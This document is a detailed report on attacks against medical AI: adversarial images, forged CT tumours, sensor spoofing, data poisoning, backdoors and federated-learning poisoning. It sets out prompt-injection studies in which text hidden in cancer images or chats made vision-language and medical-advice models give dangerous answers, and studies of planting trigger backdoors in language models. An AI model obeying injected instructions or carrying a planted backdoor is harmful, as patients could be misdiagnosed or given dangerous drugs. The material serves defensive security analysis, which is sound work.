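Access control takes fewer resources and doesn't affect the model's accuracy. If a model is trained on one clinic's HIV patients, letting only that clinic's doctors use it excludes most potential attackers. Access control can't protect a model that the clinic has already published.

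Hospitals can train a synthetic data generator with differential privacy. Every record it produces then has the same guarantee, however many people receive copies. However, this can make the data much less useful. In one experiment in Mohammadi and colleagues' review, the AUC for artificial health records fell from 0.80 to 0.68 at ε = 10 and 0.66 at ε = 1.

### Why keeping records at the hospital isn't enough

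Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, but the model still learns from those records. Suppose two hospitals each calculate the average gradient for their own patients, and a server averages the two results, weighted by the number of patients at each hospital. The result is exactly the gradient they would have got by pooling their records. Most projects let each hospital take several steps before sending an update, so the match isn't exact, but every patient still influences the finished model. An attacker can therefore try to extract information about patients by querying the model, without knowing which hospital holds their records.

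Hospitals can address both weaknesses by clipping each patient's contribution, adding noise, and sending the result through secure aggregation. The server then can't read any one hospital's update, and the noise limits what the finished model reveals about any one patient.

### Can small devices bear the cost?

A small diagnostic network like those Knolle and colleagues trained has about 1.5 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one gradient takes 6 megabytes, about as much as four hours of ECG from the hypothetical heart monitor described earlier. Private training needs a separate gradient for every record, so a batch of 64 would take 384 megabytes if the device stored all the gradients at once. Aroua and colleagues warn that simple programs that do this can run out of memory. A device could instead clip each gradient and add it to a running total before calculating the next,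 but this takes longer. A phone could use either method, but a heart patch probably couldn't store the model.

Adding noise to the readings themselves takes far less computing power, and Zaman and colleagues consider noise-based methods well suited to small devices. Suppose a patch reports once a day whether it detected an irregular rhythm. It sends the true answer with a probability of three in four and the opposite answer otherwise. This gives an ε of about 1.1 for each report and needs almost no computation. With reports from 10,000 patients, researchers could still estimate how common irregular rhythms are to within about two percentage points.

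But a quarter of the reports are wrong, so a doctor can't use them to treat the patient. The privacy guarantee also weakens with every report, and ε reaches about 15 after 14 days. Mohammadi and colleagues note that adding noise before data leaves the device has not stopped some of the more sophisticated attacks.

Homomorphic encryption is probably too slow for a patch, and multiparty computation would drain the battery by keeping the radio on. Most patches don't need any of these methods, because they send ordinary encrypted recordings to a company that trains the model on its own servers. Those servers can handle the extra computation that private training requires. But the company also holds all the original recordings, and private training does not prevent their theft.

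### When does a trained model count as anonymous?

European privacy law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so developers would like their models to qualify. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It rejected the idea that a model is anonymous simply because it contains parameters instead of records. Regulators have to decide case by case. According to the law firm Hunton's *EDPB publishes opinion on processing of personal data*, two things must both be insignificant:

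- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

The assessment has to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The law firm William Fry lists membership inference and model inversion among these methods. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out that the opinion leaves out the special rules for sensitive categories such as health data, so a medical developer can't treat it as complete guidance.

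An attack's low average success rate is weak evidence on its own that a model protects patients, because the most exposed patients may still be at high risk. A small differential privacy bound (ε) for each patient would be much stronger evidence, because it also limits attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Whether data counts as personal under EU law has since come to depend more on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) explain in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB adopted this approach in July 2026 in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The public consultation ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside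 Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and the final version will replace advice from 2014.

Under this approach, heart recordings labelled only with serial numbers would remain personal data for iRhythm, which can match the numbers to names. They might be anonymous for a laboratory that has no realistic way to identify the patients. The same reasoning could apply to a model. A software company with no patient records may be unable to learn anything about an individual from it, while a hospital could test whether its own patients' X-rays were used to train it. A developer who lets anyone download the model would have to assume that some of those people have records to test.

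## Changing a scan, signal or prompt to change the diagnosis

An attacker who can change a diagnostic model's input can change the diagnosis without altering the model. Some changes are too faint for a doctor to see and mislead only the software, but a forged tumour can mislead the doctor too. If the model reads text, the attacker can also hide an instruction in a scan or message.

All of these attacks require a way to change the file or signal before the model processes it. An attacker may need only a stolen PACS login or an image server that lets strangers add files. People who submit their own scans, for example to an insurer, can alter them without breaking into any system.

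### How a tiny change fools a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Developers use the gradient to shift a model's parameters so that its error shrinks. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and use the gradient to shift each pixel so that the error grows. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

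*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to *x*)

Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ is the altered one, and the loss is a measure of the model's error. The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel, and ε sets how far each pixel moves. (This ε has nothing to do with the ε of differential privacy.)

Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adds up the results. A score of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability of disease. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the weights have an average size of 0.05, ignoring their signs. The attacker sets ε to 0.004, about one of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file, then darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002 on average, but together they lower it by:

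10,000 × 0.05 × 0.004 = 2

The score falls from 1 to −1, and the probability of disease falls from 73% to 27%.

Random noise of the same strength would hardly change the score. If all the weights were the same size, random shifts of 0.004 up or down would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. A model can therefore work well with a noisy scanner and still fail when someone attacks it.

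Deep networks are more complex, so one step may not be enough. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value.

### Attacks with and without the model's parameters

An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient exactly. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested white-box attacks on models that detect malaria in microscope images and are meant to run on portable devices. They shrank one network to about a quarter of its size by rounding its parameters to 8-bit integers, and it was still 97.9% accurate. Rounding did not protect the network from PGD, which cut its accuracy to zero, even though the network had held up against the one-step attack. A model stored on a portable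 device may also be easier to copy than one on a company's server, and a copy would give the attacker the parameters.

An attacker with only black-box access can try many small changes and keep the ones that work. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) did this to a model that outlines lumps in the thyroid gland. Their program could send the model 500 versions of each image and received only the outline for each. They measured the damage with the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines of equal size that share 47% of their area score 0.47.

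On 31 unaltered test images, the model's outlines had an average Dice score of 0.76 against radiologists' outlines. One attack strengthened the natural graininess of ultrasound near the edge of the lump and lowered the score to 0.47. Another disturbed the image's texture and lowered it to 0.65. A general-purpose attack that changed single pixels had almost no effect with the same number of queries, so knowing how ultrasound images look made the attacks much more effective.

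These results are closer to a worst case than to a real attack, because the program used the radiologists' outlines to judge which changes did the most damage. A real attacker could instead try to move the model's outline as far as possible from its first answer. Dietrich and McShannon also calculated how similar the altered images were to the originals, but did not ask radiologists whether they could see the difference.

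Some attackers can't send hundreds of test images without someone noticing. They can attack a **substitute model** instead:

1. The attacker collects images like those the target model analyses.
2. The attacker labels them with the target's own answers, or uses a public dataset that already has labels.
3. The attacker trains a substitute on these images.
4. The attacker makes adversarial examples with the substitute's gradient.
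5. The attacker sends the finished images to the target.

This is a transfer attack, which can work because models trained for the same task often rely on similar features. Its success varies greatly. Hasan and colleagues' compressed malaria model still classified 81% of transferred images correctly, so most of the attacks failed.

*LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did much better with a method that changes only the diseased area and targets the features that matter most to the substitute. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on average against models that graded eye disease from retinal images, but only 37% of the time against models that sorted skin images into benign and malignant. The substitute and target models had all started from networks trained on the same collection of everyday photos, which probably helped. The paper gives the maximum change per pixel as 0.01 in one place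 and 0.1 in another. A change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, which a doctor might well notice.

Changes to heart traces need to be smooth, because shifting each voltage separately produces jagged steps that no heart would make. In 2020, Han and colleagues made smooth changes to single-lead ECGs, and a neural network misclassified 74% of the traces it had previously classified correctly. iRhythm's technicians could correct some of these errors, but in two weeks of heartbeats they might miss an episode that the algorithm had labelled as normal.

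### Redrawing a chest X-ray

The attacks described so far add a pattern to an existing image. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that redraws the whole X-ray. The program compresses the X-ray and adds noise, then uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to remove the noise, guided by a short text description that includes a made-up word with no fixed meaning. The attack adjusts how the program turns this text into numbers until the redrawn X-ray fools the diagnostic model. This requires white-box access because the program uses the diagnostic model's gradient.

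The table shows how well three networks detected atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, before and after each attack. The figures are AUCs, and a value below 0.5 means the network tended to rank healthy patients as more likely to be ill than patients who had the condition.

| Network | Unaltered X-rays | One-step attack | PGD | Redrawn X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
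| ResNet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

A clinician gave 95.9% of the redrawn X-rays the same reading as the originals, so the attack usually changed the model's answer without changing the clinician's. When the models had to look for many diseases at once, the clinician's reading stayed the same for only 73.8%. In the rest, the generator may have changed the visible signs of disease, so a model that changed its answer may have been right. Only one clinician seems to have taken part, and Pal and colleagues say the test needs several radiologists.

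The comparison probably makes the older attacks look weaker than they are. PGD is normally at least as strong as the one-step attack when the attacker has the model's parameters, yet it hardly affected two of the three networks. The one-step attack also left obvious noise across the X-rays. The experiment is good evidence that redrawing can fool a model, but weaker evidence that it works better than a well-tuned older attack.

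### Defences against altered pixels

In adversarial training, developers add correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. They can also preprocess each image, such as by blurring or compressing it, to try to remove the attacker's pattern. Pal and colleagues tried both defenses with the EfficientNet trained to detect many diseases. Its AUC on unaltered X-rays was 0.80.

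| Defence | One-step attack | PGD | Redrawn X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Blurring | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| JPEG compression | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial training, 50% altered images | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial training, 75% altered images | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Adversarial training worked best, but even then the model was of little use for diagnosis. This training also takes a lot of computation and often makes a model less accurate on ordinary images.

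Preprocessing helped the thyroid model more. After the graininess attack, blurring the image and removing isolated bright or dark pixels raised the Dice score from 0.47 to 0.57, recovering about a third of the loss. It made almost no difference on unaltered images, so a hospital would lose little by using it. None of the three defences that Dietrich and McShannon tried clearly helped against the texture attack, although 31 images were too few to rule out a small benefit. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the defences, but one who did could blur each trial image before choosing the best change.

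Another approach is to detect altered images and send them to a person. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add a little random noise to each image and check whether the model's score moves much. A genuine image usually keeps roughly the same score. In a deep network, an adversarial example often depends on a precise pattern of pixel values, so noise disrupts it and the score moves back towards the right answer. (The simple model with 10,000 pixels would not benefit, because noise would leave the attacker's shift of 2 in place.)

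On chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal images, this test caught 94.8% of altered images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. Those rates are impressive in a laboratory where many of the images are altered, but the test would be less useful where few are. If ten scans in 100,000 were altered, it would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 3,000 genuine scans. Only about one flag in 300 would be right, so staff would probably soon stop taking the flags seriously. An attacker who knew about the test could also look for changes that survive noise.

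Some attacks use a small visible patch instead of a faint pattern. The patch could be a sticker or an object in front of the camera, so the attacker wouldn't have to alter a file. In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) filter out suspicious areas before classifying the image. Their model correctly classified 79.8% of everyday photos without patches and 46.3% with four patches, each covering 1% of the image. They also tested the filter on X-rays, but with natural flaws such as scanner noise, so its value against a deliberate patch on an X-ray is unknown.

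A radiologist who reads the scan without relying on the model is a good defence against all of these changes, because the disease is still visible. But if a hospital uses AI to decide which scans to read first, a false "normal" could harm a patient by delaying the reading of an urgent scan.

### Adding and removing tumours

A forged finding also changes what the radiologist sees. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make convincing fake images by training against another that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the middle, uses the first network to fill the gap with a tumour or with healthy tissue that matches its surroundings, and puts the cube back. The forgery takes milliseconds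 and can run automatically.

Three radiologists read the scans without knowing about the attack. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with forged tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those whose tumours the software had removed. Mirsky and colleagues then told them about the attack and gave them another 20 scans. The forged tumours still fooled them 60% of the time, and the removals 87%. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) notes that the radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. The researchers also tested an AI screening model that had won a million-dollar lung cancer competition, and it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan had been altered in the blind trial.

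Removed tumours are probably harder to spot than forged ones because nothing in the image looks wrong. A radiologist who suspects a forged tumour can examine it closely or order another scan, but has no particular place to look for one that has been removed.

The team also showed that an attacker could access the scans. With the hospital's permission, they secretly placed a small computer between a CT scanner and the network, then used it to intercept and alter scans. Encrypting that connection and checking the identity of the receiving computer would have made this much harder. Neither measure would stop an intruder who had already taken over the scanner's workstation or the PACS.

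### Can radiologists recognise a generated X-ray?

In 2019, forging a scan took a specially trained network, but now anyone can ask a general-purpose AI model for a fake X-ray. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at real X-rays and ones that ChatGPT had made. Before they knew the study's purpose, only 41% of them, apparently seven of the 17, noticed AI-generated images. Once they knew that some were fake, they told real from fake 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference.

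Four AI models did about as well, with scores from 57% to 85%. One of them, GPT-4o, had generated the fake images but did not detect all of them.

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two newer image models to generate X-rays that matched findings in real patients' reports. In half the cases, they also supplied a real, normal X-ray from another person of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists then judged each image on its own. The table shows how often they recognised the fakes.

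| Image model | From a description alone | From a description and a normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 63.5% | 37.8% |

The radiologists also mistook 7.6% of the real X-rays for fakes. Starting from a real X-ray makes a fake more convincing because much of the anatomy and texture is already right. When a radiologist had missed one of these fakes, the researchers showed it again beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists then picked out the fake about four times in five. Hospitals rarely have a suitable real image to compare, and these radiologists were looking for fakes, which made up 80% of the images. A busy radiologist with no reason to suspect a fake would probably catch fewer.

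The radiologists in these tests also had an easier task than they would in a hospital attack. They had to decide whether an image was real, while Mirsky's radiologists had to diagnose the patient. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the fakes showed the disease correctly, so a convincing fake might still have puzzled a specialist who studied it.

A patient's older scans offer some protection against forged ones. If an attacker replaces an X-ray with a generated one, the ribs and lungs may not match those in earlier images. Software of the kind Packhäuser and colleagues built to re-identify patients could flag the mismatch. It would be much less likely to detect a small forged tumour in an otherwise genuine scan.

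Software that looks for the forgery itself is less proven. *Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles* (Ali, Basha and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.5% accuracy at recognising brain scans with added or removed tumours. But its AUC of 0.80 is surprisingly low for that accuracy, and it gives two different totals for the altered scans, 604 and 654. Even if the accuracy is right, it applies to forgeries made with the methods used in the study, and a detector may fail on fakes from a newer generator.

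### Signing the image at the scanner

A digital signature reveals tampering without anyone having to judge whether an image looks genuine. The scanner calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The radiologist's viewer or the AI tool then recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, so the check detects a faint adversarial pattern as easily as a forged tumour.

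RSNA's press release recommends that equipment automatically attach a signature linked to the technologist when it captures an image. It also recommends invisible watermarks. Wang and colleagues recommend logging every transfer and checking DICOM headers. Neither study tested these measures. DICOM already supports digital signatures, but they help only if the scanner creates them and every later program checks them.

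Hospitals also change image files for good reasons. Compressing a scan or removing the patient's name can invalidate a signature that covers the whole file. The hospital then has to sign the new version, and whoever controls the signing computer can sign a forgery. Old scanners may not be able to sign files. A signature also can't show that the right patient was in the scanner, or that there was no patch on the patient's skin.

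Signatures would be most effective against an outsider who alters files on the network or the PACS. They could also help an insurer, but only if it rejects unsigned images. Until most scanners can sign images, that rule would also reject images from many honest patients.

### Instructions hidden in a scan or a message

Some newer medical tools use language models that can read both images and text. These models receive instructions and data through the same channel and can confuse the two. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as an input that the model interprets as instructions instead of data. A user can type the instruction directly, or an outsider can hide it in something the model will read later, such as a scan, a referral letter or a web page.

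In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models to describe images of 18 cancers, including CT scans, ultrasound images and photographs of skin. They then added an instruction to state that the organ looked healthy, either in the text of the request, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

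| Model | Without a hidden instruction | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Anyone who can write a sentence on an image can carry out the attack, without a gradient, a substitute model or knowledge of how the model works. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, tiny or faint lettering, which a person could easily overlook, worked about as well as large lettering. Faint lettering worked much less well on the two Claude models, perhaps because they had trouble reading it.

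All four models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may resist hidden text better. The four models were also poor at finding cancer even without it, so no hospital should have relied on them. The comparison still shows that the hidden text changed their answers.

Attackers can also manipulate language models that advise patients. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations. An attacker slipped instructions to the model in half of them, and the other half served as a comparison. The attack succeeded in 94.4% of the conversations where it was tried, and in 91.7% of the most dangerous cases, which included recommending drugs such as thalidomide during pregnancy, when they can severely harm the baby. Because the conversations were simulated, they don't show how many patients would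 follow the advice. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, examined these attacks on models that advise surgeons.

Defences that rely on the model's own judgement have had mixed results. Clusmann and colleagues told the models to behave ethically, which cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. They also had a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first answer. This didn't protect those three models either, probably because the second copy could also read the hidden instruction.

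A signature doesn't solve this problem either, because hospitals often receive scans from outside clinics, and a clinic's computer could sign an image that already contains the hidden text. Hospitals can search images and documents for text that doesn't belong there before a model reads them, although the search may miss faint lettering. They can also limit what the model can do. A model that can read only one patient's record can't reveal a list of everyone with HIV, whatever an attacker tells it. A doctor who looks at the scan will usually still see the cancer, because the hidden text doesn't remove it.

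### False readings from sensors

An attacker may be able to mislead a bedside monitor or an insulin pump with just a false number in the right format, without an adversarial example. The attacker might interfere with the sensor, change its messages in transit, send fake messages that appear to come from it, or record normal readings and replay them while the patient's condition gets worse.

The danger depends on what the receiving device does. If a ward monitor shows a falsely abnormal heart rate, a nurse may come and check the patient's pulse. A falsely normal reading is worse because nobody comes to check. If an automated insulin system receives a falsely high glucose value, it may give insulin the patient doesn't need, and too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death.

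Each message can carry a code that only a device with the right secret key can calculate. The code exposes changed or invented messages, and a counter or time stamp in the message exposes replayed ones. These codes need little computation, so even small sensors can usually calculate them, but older devices may not use them. They don't help if someone has tampered with the sensor, because it will send a false reading with a valid code.

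The receiving device can also reject implausible values, such as a jump in glucose from 100 to 300 mg/dL in five minutes, which is almost certainly an error. An attacker could get around this rule by raising the reading by 10 mg/dL every five minutes, reaching 300 in 100 minutes, which looks much like the effect of a large meal. A firm limit on how much insulin the pump can give in an hour is a better last defence because it works even if nobody detects the attack. However, the limit has to allow enough insulin for real meals, so an attack could still do some harm. Patients can check a surprising reading with a finger-prick test, and a second sensor makes the attack harder.

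### Why not do something simpler?

Anyone who can alter a scan in a hospital's PACS can probably also delete it, file it under another patient's name or rewrite the report. All of these can harm the patient, and none requires any knowledge of AI. One could therefore argue that researchers have spent years studying an attack that a rational criminal would not choose.

People committing fraud often don't have to break into a system to alter a scan, because they submit the image themselves. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* that insurers' growing use of software to approve claims would give doctors and companies a reason to alter images. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could now edit a normal X-ray of their own chest to show disease, then use it to claim insurance money or a disability certificate. The ChatGPT study's lead author told Diagnostic Imaging (2026)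 that fake X-rays could also turn up in lawsuits, or in cases of Munchausen syndrome, in which people pretend to be ill. A fraudster could submit a sick friend's X-ray instead, but the friend's ribs and lungs might not match the fraudster's earlier scans, and an edited version of the fraudster's own X-ray should match better.

An attacker may also forge a scan to avoid detection. Staff would notice a missing scan or a ransom demand, but a forged scan may pass as real, and if the diagnosis later proves wrong, the hospital may blame the radiologist. This matters to someone who wants to harm one particular patient, such as a politician, without starting an investigation. But filing a scan under the wrong name can also look like an honest mistake, so stealth alone isn't always a reason to choose forgery, which is more complicated.

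Software can also alter far more scans than a person could. Mirsky's program makes each change in milliseconds, so malware on a busy network could alter every chest CT that passes through. But this would make the attack much easier to discover, because doctors would soon notice a sudden rise in lung cancer or biopsies that kept finding healthy tissue. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to alter only a few scans and lose most of the advantage of scale, though one who wanted doctors to stop trusting their scans might prefer to be discovered.

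The objection is strongest against faint pixel changes in a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan. The attacker has to get into the network, obtain the model or a good substitute, and hope the radiologist believes the software over the image. Forged findings make more sense there because they can mislead the radiologist directly. Faint changes are a more realistic threat where software decides alone, as when an insurer approves routine claims automatically. The objection hardly applies to hidden instructions, since writing a sentence on an image is about as simple as an attack can be.

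## Corrupting the training data or the model itself

An altered scan misleads a model about one patient, but corrupting the training data (data poisoning) or tampering with the finished model can affect every later patient. The error lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model, and the attacker may have left the hospital or company long before it harms anyone. But the attacker has to act early and can't be sure the developer will use the bad data.

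### Wrong labels

The simplest way to poison training data is to give a genuine scan or heart trace the wrong label. The people who supply the labels are best placed to do this, such as ECG technicians, contractors who annotate images, and doctors whose reports become training labels. An outsider could do it by adding mislabeled files to an image server that accepts uploads from strangers, if the hospital later trains a model on those files.

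Scattered wrong labels often do little damage. Suppose 1,000 training scans show a small early tumour. If someone relabels 100 of them as healthy, the model learns that such scans show cancer about 90% of the time and still flags them. If 600 are relabelled, that figure drops to about 40%, and a model with a threshold of 0.5 would start to miss these tumours. An attacker who wants to hide one kind of disease therefore has to concentrate the wrong labels on scans that show it.

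Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, tested the effect of wrong ECG labels on a model split between participants and a server. Each participant runs the first layers and the server runs the rest, which suits low-power devices. Some participants changed the labels on their own heartbeat data without knowing anything about the model. Changing labels at random or swapping them for the most opposite label did more damage than relabelling one chosen type of heartbeat. The targeted attack is no safer for patients, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden will try not to affect the model's overall performance.

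A developer can detect this kind of damage by testing the model on correctly labelled records. The test misses the damage if its records come from the same corrupted archive, because the model then scores well by repeating the wrong labels.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in the input. To create one, the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and gives them all the label they want the model to return. During training, the model learns both the real signs of disease and a false association between the trigger and that label.

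In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) planted a backdoor in a small network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Tamang added a white square near the bottom right corner of 1% of the training images, about 47 X-rays, and labelled them as normal. The trained model then classified 98.9% of new pneumonia X-rays with the square as normal. On X-rays without the square, it was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a model trained on clean data. The images were only 28 pixels square, so the result is weak evidence of how many full-size scans an attacker would need to alter.

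A backdoor's trigger can be invisible. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in devices that read brain signals, describes a backdoor whose trigger is a particular way of filtering the signal. In another attack, the poisoned recordings look the same as clean ones and have correct labels, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

An attacker who uses an artificial trigger must later get it into the patient's scan, and anyone who can do that could also alter the scan directly. The backdoor is still easier to use, because the same mark works on any patient at any hospital that has the model, and the mark could be a sticker on the skin. A trigger that occurs naturally, such as the image style of one brand of scanner, needs no later access.

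### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a backdoor makes it wrong on the 0.1% of cases that carry a trigger. In a test of 10,000 patients, the backdoor affects ten, and accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, to about 94.9%. Nobody would notice this drop, because choosing a different 10,000 patients would typically change the result by about 0.2 points. The backdoor is even harder to detect if the trigger is a mark that only the attacker uses, because the test set won't contain it and accuracy won't fall at all.

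*Isolate Trigger* (2025) cites experiments on photographs that also found that inspecting a model's performance rarely reveals the poisoning. The success of backdoors in these experiments varied widely with the network's design and the type of trigger, so an attacker who can't see the developer's choices runs a real risk of failing.

### How much poison does it take?

Developers used to assume that a large dataset would dilute a few bad examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

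With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset). The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

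A likely reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on more of them does not correct what the poisoned ones taught the model to produce after it.

The result is limited because producing gibberish is much simpler than giving a plausible wrong diagnosis. In a related experiment, further training on clean text also gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release.

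In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) extend the finding to medicine and write that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of the dataset's size. This claim goes further than the evidence, because many of the success rates they collected come from general benchmarks, including everyday photos, and their eight hospital attacks are hypothetical. The number needed for a real scan-reading model could be lower or much higher.

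Poisoned data without a trigger has to compete with correct information. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues put false medical articles into a copy of the Pile, a collection of training text. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US patient safety agency, describes the study as a simulation, so it did not poison any public model. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team used AI to write 150,000 articles within 24 hours. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation took 2,000 articles and led to 4.8% more harmful content.

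That is a modest increase from poisoning 0.001% of the data, but it can affect anyone who asks a relevant question because the attack needs no trigger. The usual medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, where some of the researchers work. The team is developing a check that compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. The check doesn't depend on how an error got into the model, but it can only be as complete as the database and may wrongly flag new findings.

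Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) needed far more poisoned data in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 summaries of real hospital notes, paired with either sensible or harmful advice, and tested them on 200 other summaries. The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation.

| Recommendation | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
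|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The poisoned models behind these figures were trained only on harmful answers. Mixing in clean answers weakened the attack, and in some tests it reached full strength only when about 75% of the examples were harmful. The 250-document result is compatible with this because that attack used a trigger, which lets a model learn both clean and harmful behaviour. Here, the clean and harmful examples answered the same question in opposite ways, so the model could not learn both.

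### Harmful updates in federated learning

A hospital in a federated learning project can poison its own records or alter the update it sends to the server. An outsider who breaks into one hospital's systems can do the same. If the participants are patients' phones or home monitors, there are many more machines to break into.

*A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* gives the formula that a malicious participant tries to minimise when it plants a backdoor:

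(1 − β) × error on ordinary records + β × error on records with the trigger

The second error is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. β ranges from 0 to 1. A small β keeps the model accurate on ordinary patients, so the update looks legitimate, while a large β installs the backdoor faster.

Plain averaging offers little protection. Suppose five hospitals send changes for one parameter of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −20. The average is −3.16, so one hospital has reversed the direction that the other four agreed on. Robust averaging replaces the mean with a statistic less sensitive to extremes, such as the median, which here is 1.0, close to the other four hospitals' average of 1.05. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Learning for Robust Anomaly Detection* compares plain averaging with a method that gives less weight to less trusted participants. In tests on security sensors, not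 medical devices, plain averaging did badly when 20% or 30% of participants were malicious.

Robust averaging has two known weaknesses. Abtahi and colleagues point out that attackers can keep their updates within the normal range. A hospital that sends 0.9 when its honest value would be 1.1 barely moves the median, but small shifts across millions of parameters and many rounds can add up to a backdoor. The method can also suppress updates from honest hospitals with unusual patients, such as children's hospitals and rare-disease clinics. Their updates may fall far from the median, so the model learns less from them.

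### Hiding updates or inspecting them

With secure aggregation, the server would receive only the five hospitals' total, −15.8. That total would show that something was wrong, but the server couldn't take a median or identify the hospital responsible. Giving the server each hospital's update would solve that problem but expose patients' records to gradient inversion again.

Several compromises give up part of one goal:

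- Each hospital can supply a cryptographic proof that its update is within a size limit, without revealing the update. With a limit of 2, the attacker could send −2 at worst, and the average would be 0.44 instead of −3.16. The proofs take extra computation and don't stop a small, carefully chosen update.
- The server can add up updates in small groups and compare the totals. Larger groups hide each hospital better, but one attacker then spoils more honest work. A project with five hospitals is too small for this.
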